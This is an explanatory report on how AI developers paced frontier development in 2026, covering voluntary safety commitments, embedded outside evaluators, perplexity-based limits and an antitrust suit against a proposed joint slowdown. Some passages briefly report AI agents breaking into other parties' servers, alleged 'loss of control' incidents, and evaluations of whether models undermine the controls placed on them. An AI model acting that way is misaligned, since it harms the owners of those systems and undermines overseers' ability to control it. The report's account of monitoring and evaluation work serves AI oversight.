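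In November, Anthropic described a delay to its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that the company had moved the start from November to January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, and that it had let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

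A delay of fixed length holds back more progress when progress is faster. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve at its earlier pace. If a generation of models took four months to build, adding Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, while adding the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. Amodei says that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

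These decisions are different from promises about the future. A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's servers has selfish reasons to stop, because another incident could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company might therefore make even an expensive pause after an incident without any concern for the public. Once the pause ends, nothing obliges the company to make another. A promise like the one Anthropic withdrew has to restrain the company before an incident, when it would prefer to continue.

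OpenAI came closest in August to keeping such a promise. Its framework required it to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it held back some work on Astra. But OpenAI itself judged when the safeguards were adequate, and it began releasing Astra less than four weeks after first raising the possibility that the model was Critical.

The pauses are still evidence that a leading company can hold back alone for weeks or months despite competition. OpenAI stopped training its best models in the same week that Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Anthropic put off its next training run without any assurance from OpenAI. The pauses are weaker evidence about promises, because neither company had committed in advance to most of what it did. Anthropic has committed in advance to a 14-day wait, but it announced this only at the end of November,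 so the commitment has hardly been tested.

### The race to the top and the evaluators

The "race to the top" could spread unilateral commitments even though nobody can enforce them. Besides the influence of recruits and customers, Amodei expects other companies to adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. He also expects the public to oversee the industry better when it can read detailed analyses of the risks. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

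Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, so its example encourages others to race too. He thinks Anthropic could set an example in safety from second place. Amodei accepts that this would work to some extent, but less well. Mowshowitz also worries that rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about a practice Anthropic is known for, since people who want a job there need to fit in and may praise the practice for that reason.

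There is a little evidence that customers reward restraint. Atlas Daily reported that Anthropic's app reached the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's demands in early 2026. Publicity alone might explain the rise.

Embedded evaluators are a better test of the race to the top that Amodei hopes for, because Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. If the race works, OpenAI should have provided something close to what Anthropic did.

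Anthropic started giving a METR team employee-like access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators could look at that information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

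CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they conceal. Other evaluators have less freedom, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks and needs approval to publish.

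OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

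But their access is narrower than the pledge implied. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and states that the access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce can examine a few models, selected evaluations and the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more, though Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members. Transluce takes no payment for the work. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

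This last restriction matters for pacing because a company could use an unreleased model to build the next one for months before the public saw either. Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Both organisations can explain publicly how such restrictions affected their conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as a way to meet its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's 12 September pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI calls this a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader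 access in early 2027, so it may yet come closer to the original pledge.

The reasons for OpenAI's decision are also unclear. Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing the company, while ITPro attributes the decision to political pressure. The Accord, the summer's incidents and Anthropic's example all came before the agreements, so nobody can tell how much Anthropic's example contributed. It is fair to conclude that the practice spread within about two months and that OpenAI adopted a weaker version.

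Even Anthropic's evaluators will be able to show the public only part of what they see. METR's work on research acceleration, which began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, shows how the two sides handle sensitive evidence. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was causing the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

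His argument is reasonable, and evaluators can still be useful for pacing despite the redactions. A rival deciding whether to hold back mainly needs to know how fast Anthropic is moving, and METR published an estimate of that without revealing the methods behind it. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms suggests that such information could help sustain restraint. The rival would still have to trust METR, because it couldn't check the estimate against the redacted evidence. It would also have to trust Anthropic to keep admitting evaluators after an unfavourable report, which no law requires.

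### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. The price fell below that level in the week before Amodei's essay of 30 November, then rose by about 10% to $101.10 that day, according to Global News. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because Common Dreams reported that the essay appeared that night. Investors' purchases in the record-breaking flotation are better evidence, because the prospectus had already disclosed a delay.

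American securities law makes it harder for Anthropic to break a public commitment secretly. The law shields listed companies from liability for many forecasts that come with adequate warnings, but it does not shield forecasts made in an initial public offering. A delay described in the prospectus therefore has more legal weight than one described in an essay. Anthropic can still change its mind openly, because the law entitles investors to accurate information about a pause but does not require the company to carry it out.

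Company law also gives Anthropic's directors some protection from shareholders who think safety is costing them too much. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have failed to do this, but in a private company they need to own at least 2% of the shares, while in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough. Bullock calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar company, and 2% of that would be $20 billion.

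Far more investors can therefore bring such a case than before, whether they think a pause wastes money or the company is neglecting the public. But Delaware law gives wide discretion to directors who are well informed and have no conflict of interest, so either kind of case would be hard to win. Members of the public can't sue on this ground unless they own enough shares.

The listing also lets investors react to Anthropic's competitive position every day through its share price. Global News took the short 14-day wait as a sign of investor pressure. That may be right, although Anthropic had investors and rivals before it listed, and nine months earlier it had withdrawn its original promise to pause. In January it will have to either start its next pretraining run or extend the delay, and shareholders will be able to respond within minutes.

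## Joint promises by AI developers to governments, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have also made joint promises to governments, most prominently the White House commitments of 2023, the commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the White House Accord of 2026. Each covers several rival companies, and no court can directly enforce any of them, so together they offer a test of whether joint participation alone can make restraint last.

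### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. Their other commitments were to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

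None of the White House commitments limited how fast a company could develop AI. They had no fixed end date, and the companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Neither the White House nor the companies set up a way to check compliance, and the commitments named no penalty for breaking them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and checked whether each of the 16 companies had met each one. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The companies' average score was 53%.

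| Share of items met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Scores varied just as much between promises. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, partly because several companies received full marks for making no audio or image models. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities averaged 34%, and the security of model weights had the lowest average, with 11 companies scoring zero. Every company had described its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Companies mostly kept the promises that suited them, but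 there were exceptions. Eight showed no evidence of a programme to reward people who report vulnerabilities, although such programmes are cheap and work better the more people hear of them.

A low score can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without disclosing this. Secrecy makes some sense for the security of model weights, and only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of items, compared with about half if they had guessed at the same overall rate.

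Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The average score for weight security is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Since only five companies scored above zero and none above 66.7%, the average can't have exceeded 20.8%, so the lower figure is probably right. The group averages also imply that one of the September signatories, most likely Adobe, scored higher than listed.

Nobody scored the companies before they signed, which is a bigger gap for judging durability. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September ones 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Six of the seven July signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety, and they took the top six places. Inflection, which signed in July but never joined the Forum, scored 37%.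 It had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, which could explain the low score by itself, so the result may not mean that the Forum did more good than signing early.

### Seoul and the promise to stop

The Seoul commitments demanded more and had a broader set of signatories. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), Zhipu (China), and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates).

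Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In extreme cases, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

No other joint promise by AI developers to governments has come as close to a pacing agreement. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the general form of such a promise, in which a company whose model has a certain dangerous capability delays development or release until certain safeguards are in place. This rule causes little delay while safety work keeps up with capabilities, but could cause long delays once safety work falls behind. If the signatories had shared a common threshold,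 the state of safety research would have limited how fast each of them could move.

The Seoul commitments set no common threshold. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* reproduces the full text, under which each company sets its own threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and itself assesses whether a model has crossed it. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons. A company that reaches its threshold can therefore either stop or announce a new one and carry on.

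The companies have also been vague about their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds, although the Seoul text calls for an explanation. Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and it shared its list of worrying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities only with selected organisations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* treats a threshold as a sign that a model needs closer inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards, which is weaker than a limit no company may cross.

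The signatories promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to its benefit. They appointed nobody to check compliance and agreed on no penalty, and there was already some reason to worry about that. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, four leading developers had agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Nearly six months later, three of them had reportedly not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

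Most of the signatories kept their promise to write a safety framework. In the months after Seoul, METR's *Common Elements* counted only three developers with detailed policies of this kind: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of the other large American companies had published one by the deadline in February 2025. IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu appear to have missed it. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. No government penalized any of these developers, because the commitments gave governments no means of doing so. The last recorded change to the UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was on 7 February 2025, just before the deadline, when officials added more signatories.

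*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the resulting policies of twelve developers with established practice in risk management. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54%. These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company could fully follow a framework of that quality without changing much.

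Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic later added clauses about their rivals' conduct that are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which all three had signed and which contain no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic's clause is the hardest to reconcile, because continuing without adequate safeguards is close to what the signatories promised not to do. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets its approach evolve. It wouldn't need the other signatories' consent to make that argument, and they have little reason to object when they can claim the same freedom.

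### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed calls by AI executives to slow down, but its terms do not require any company to wait. The terms, quoted at length in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, require each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator must each check that these controls work, and an independent board committee must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

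Fewer companies signed the Accord than the promises made in 2023 or at Seoul. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the earlier promises. None of the Chinese, European or Emirati developers that signed at Seoul signed the Accord.

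The companies and the administration's AI task force met on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, to set deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, called these official deadlines for a "nonbinding accord". By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. CNA reported that the signatories also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. That date is only a target for the board's review of compliance.

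These dates are harder for some companies to meet than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators at work. A company that had done nothing since September would have had four weeks to choose an auditor and negotiate access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't prescribe a testing method or a common auditor. Such a company could therefore still meet the deadline by letting its auditor see very little. Transluce's narrow access at OpenAI and METR's much wider access at Anthropic could both count as independent assessment.

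President Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", and it may also have some legal force. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relays the argument that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise. But the Accord does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust", what the sanctions are, or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. The Cato Institute worries that these gaps leave the government free to punish companies with little justification. The gaps would also allow the government to do nothing. A new developer that never signed the Accord could not be punished for breaking it.

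### Groundwork for law, or a substitute for it

Supporters of voluntary promises often describe them as a first step. The 2023 commitments were explicitly a stopgap until regulation arrived, and the Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". When the Seoul commitments came out, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

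A reader's comment below *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* illustrates how voluntary promises could lead to binding rules with the example of water companies that agree to assess the risk of sewage spills. The assessments may reduce spills only slightly, but a year later the government can require the companies to publish them, and a company that refuses looks as if it has something to hide. A promise also gives legislators a text to copy and leaves companies with less to lose from a law. Something similar has happened with AI developers' safety frameworks, which legislation now uses as a point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which placed some mandatory requirements on developers, came three months after the first White House commitments.

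The opposing argument is that a promise reduces the pressure to legislate. The Cato Institute sees this as one of the Accord's advantages, because the Accord might ease some of the concerns behind calls for regulation. Congress still hasn't replaced the 2023 commitments with legislation, more than three years after companies offered them as a stopgap. This is consistent with the argument, but Congress passes few laws on technology and might have been just as slow without the commitments.

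A law that copies a weak promise will also be weak. For example, a statute that required every developer to do what the median safety framework describes would make an 18% standard compulsory. Another reader of the Seoul text similarly argued that policymakers could write stronger rules by starting from the risks than by codifying the companies' policies.

A promise is also little help to legislators who can't read it. In August 2026, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to discuss its unpublished rules for frontier models (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). In September, a coalition asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing such models, arguing that Congress needed to see it while working on its own rules and that the public could not oversee a review process it knew so little about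 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The administration will soon have to show which approach it favors. Its task force adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days to consider how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The deadline falls in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the Accord's last target date. The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks that include the control of AI models. The task force could recommend turning the Accord's controls and audits into law, or cite them as a reason to delay legislation.

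### New governments and old promises

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he took office in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that he did not undo the voluntary commitments, and there was nothing for him to repeal. The Biden White House had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but the reminders stopped with the change of administration. It is harder to establish what the companies did afterwards, because the scores end three weeks before the handover.

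The new administration obtained its own promises from AI companies in the Accord. All six signatories except xAI had also signed in 2023. The Accord's controls and audits do not include the earlier promises to label AI-generated content and protect model weights from theft. The companies' record was weakest on weight security, and the new administration has not required them to explain why.

The change of government in Britain was less disruptive. The Conservatives, who had co-hosted the Seoul summit, lost office less than two months later. The new Labour government kept the commitments in place and added signatories in February 2025, although it could not compel existing signatories to comply.

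The Seoul commitments are also the best evidence that joining a group can change what companies do. A fixed deadline and a summit at which to present their work probably led some developers to write safety frameworks they would not otherwise have written, even if a few were preparing for regulation anyway. But publishing a document is easy, and membership did not prevent Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic from making their own policies more conditional when the promise to stop began to look burdensome. No signatory is known to have formally withdrawn, but a company can redefine its own threshold instead of withdrawing.

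Dealing with one another repeatedly did little to hold the signatories to their promises, because in 2023 and at Seoul they had no shared way to detect breaches and had not agreed how to respond to them. The Accord's auditors could help companies detect breaches if the companies let the auditors share findings with one another, but the Accord does not require companies to allow this.

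## The 2026 proposals for an industry-wide pace, and the antitrust suit against them

AI developers' joint promises to governments left each company free to set its own pace. In the second half of 2026, people at several frontier developers proposed that the industry set its pace together. Six days after the best-known proposal, four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The customers claim that the companies had already illegally agreed to slow down, although it is hard to find anything specific they had agreed to do.

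### From a petition to a plan

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employee statement of July 2026, asks the US government to support work on tools for pacing but does not ask any company to slow down. The signatories wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and left open whether anyone should use that option.

Senior people from competing companies signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several co-founders of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. That is legally riskier than asking the government to act, because American courts protect the right to petition for rules, even rules that would reduce competition, but do not extend that protection to rivals who discuss among themselves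 how fast to improve their products.

In January 2026, Amodei still thought a slowdown was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. Recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident had changed his mind by 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He now believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend.

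His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, as some supervisors do inside banks. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified.

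The middle step is the pacing agreement itself, but the essay gives no numbers for it. Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed the plan for companies thinking of joining, suggests what the terms might be. If a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate, it might have to pass alignment tests before its developer could proceed. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, how they structure training runs, or their use of AI to improve AI. Limits on computing power would be easier to check than limits on using AI to improve AI, because a huge data centre is hard to hide, while a rival can't see from outside how much of a company's research its models are doing.

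Altman endorsed the essay the same day, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also confirmed his agreement that day, according to the plaintiffs' account in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily objected that a global framework "that excludes China is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

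### A ceiling measured in perplexity

OpenAI's proposal came closer to a numerical limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, proposed shared limits on how well models may predict text.

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, the same as for a blind guess among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which would be 0 for a perfect predictor.

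The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the essay's figures for log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test data, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects more capabilities of this importance to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model, and would be about 50% between 0.70 and 0.68.

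These changes in perplexity are small compared with the changes in what the models can do. The gap between the model that solved open problems and the top of the next range is 0.06, which is less than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anyone setting a ceiling would therefore have to be accurate to two decimal places. That will become harder, because Pachocki expects each further improvement in perplexity to bring a larger leap in intelligence as models approach the lowest achievable value, and nobody knows what that value is.

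Pachocki wants developers to commit not to cross a limit until they reach a definite milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*. The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that he did not name the first limit or a starting date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) added that the milestone, how it would be measured and who would verify it were also undecided.

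On 30 November OpenAI itself took up the idea, writing that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. Tests including perplexity would help to define the thresholds, and the conditions for passing the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

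A common ceiling based on loss would be hard to apply, partly because companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. A company that divides the passage into 100 tokens reports 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 80 tokens reports 1.00. If companies had to stop when loss fell to 0.80, the first would have to stop and the second could continue. Measuring loss per character would solve that problem, but the companies would still need the same test data. OpenAI's test data comes from its private codebase, so rivals can't use it unless OpenAI shares it. A model that has trained on the test data will also get a misleadingly good score.

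Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scores about the same on Pachocki's graph as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, because OpenAI's progress in between came mostly from later training and from models that reason before answering. A ceiling slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so a ceiling would restrict more today, but a company that reached it could still put all its effort into later training.

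Even so, the measure has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out in reply to the essay that companies keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computing. A fixed limit would therefore get weaker every year.

### What the companies have agreed to

By early December no two developers had publicly agreed to a limit on pace.

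| Proposal | Public support | What companies have committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing automated AI research | 1,171 employees | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Amodei, Altman | Anthropic and OpenAI each made a separate commitment |
| Common limits on the rate of progress | Amodei, with general support from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Nothing public |
| Thresholds based on perplexity | Pachocki, Altman | OpenAI published its own figures |

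The companies have done some work together in private. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He described this as safety work, and no terms are public. Altman has also suggested that the signatories of the White House Accord could discuss perplexity when they meet to agree on standards, though agreeing on how to measure progress would not commit anyone to limiting it.

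### Why a joint slowdown can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not break section 1, even if it does so after seeing a rival slow down.

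If there was an agreement, the court usually applies the "rule of reason", weighing the agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, including price fixing and restricting output, as illegal "per se", which means they won't consider any justification. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake a third fewer loaves, the price of bread will rise even if they never mention prices.

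AI companies that slowed down together might not lose sales. Their customers would pay the same subscription for a worse model than competition would have given them, and couldn't switch to a better one because every rival would have delayed too. Each company would also save money on training. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a strong argument for pacing, but to an antitrust lawyer it sounds like a description of an illegal agreement between competitors.

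Safety is a poor defence in antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry can't justify restricting competition by arguing that it is dangerous. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, takes this case to mean that an agreement to pause could be unlawful even under the rule of reason.

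Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sees some room for a different result. The harm from AI could be catastrophic and could fall on people who never bought anything from these companies, so a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test. A 1984 Supreme Court case about college football offers a little support. The Court repeated that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised games because a sports league can't exist without some joint rules. The football authorities lost even under that standard, but AI companies could argue that safe superintelligence also can't exist without some joint rules.

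A company's legal risk depends on how firmly it commits itself. In 2023, an open letter asked all developers to pause for six months, and none did. That same year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a detailed scheme for coordinated pausing, in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models once they are notified. The developers investigate the capability and resume work once they meet defined safety conditions.

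Felstead compares several versions of the scheme. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under pressure from the public, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. If developers sign a pausing agreement, it may be automatically illegal. A middle option is for each developer to contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, much as it would under a direct agreement. Felstead's most troubling point is that commitment, notification, verification and penalties could make a pause work but are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

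Holland & Knight warns that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, gives only partial protection. The Act covers joint ventures for purposes such as research, testing and exchanging research information. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the authorities in time are liable only for actual damages, not triple. But the Act does not protect agreements that restrict the partners' other research, except where this is necessary to protect confidential information or the venture's results. Developers could probably use it for a shared laboratory that tests models for hacking ability, but a promise that each will delay training its own next model is the sort of restriction the Act leaves out.

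### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The customers filed their suit in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for one of these services. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They are asking for a jury trial, triple damages and a court order forbidding the coordination.

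The plaintiffs' evidence is almost all public. Stan reports that the complaint contains no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew he was proposing coordination, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one shows intent.

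The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down, Tom's Hardware reports, but they call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". In their view, each company should make its own products safe and be held accountable if it doesn't.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that the companies made an agreement. Competitors can form an illegal agreement without signing anything, and courts have sometimes inferred one from an open invitation followed by matching conduct. But since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to set out facts, beyond similar behavior, that make an agreement plausible. Agreeing with a rival's argument does not amount to promising to delay a product. The clearest exchange between Amodei and Altman concerned embedded evaluators, who don't reduce any company's output. The plaintiffs reportedly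 trace the coordination to the July statement, but that was a request to the government signed by individual employees.

The companies' behaviour doesn't fit a joint slowdown very well either. OpenAI had begun holding back work on GPT-6 Astra a month before the essay, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the suit. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may be more useful to the plaintiffs, who can demand documents from those discussions if a judge lets the case go ahead.

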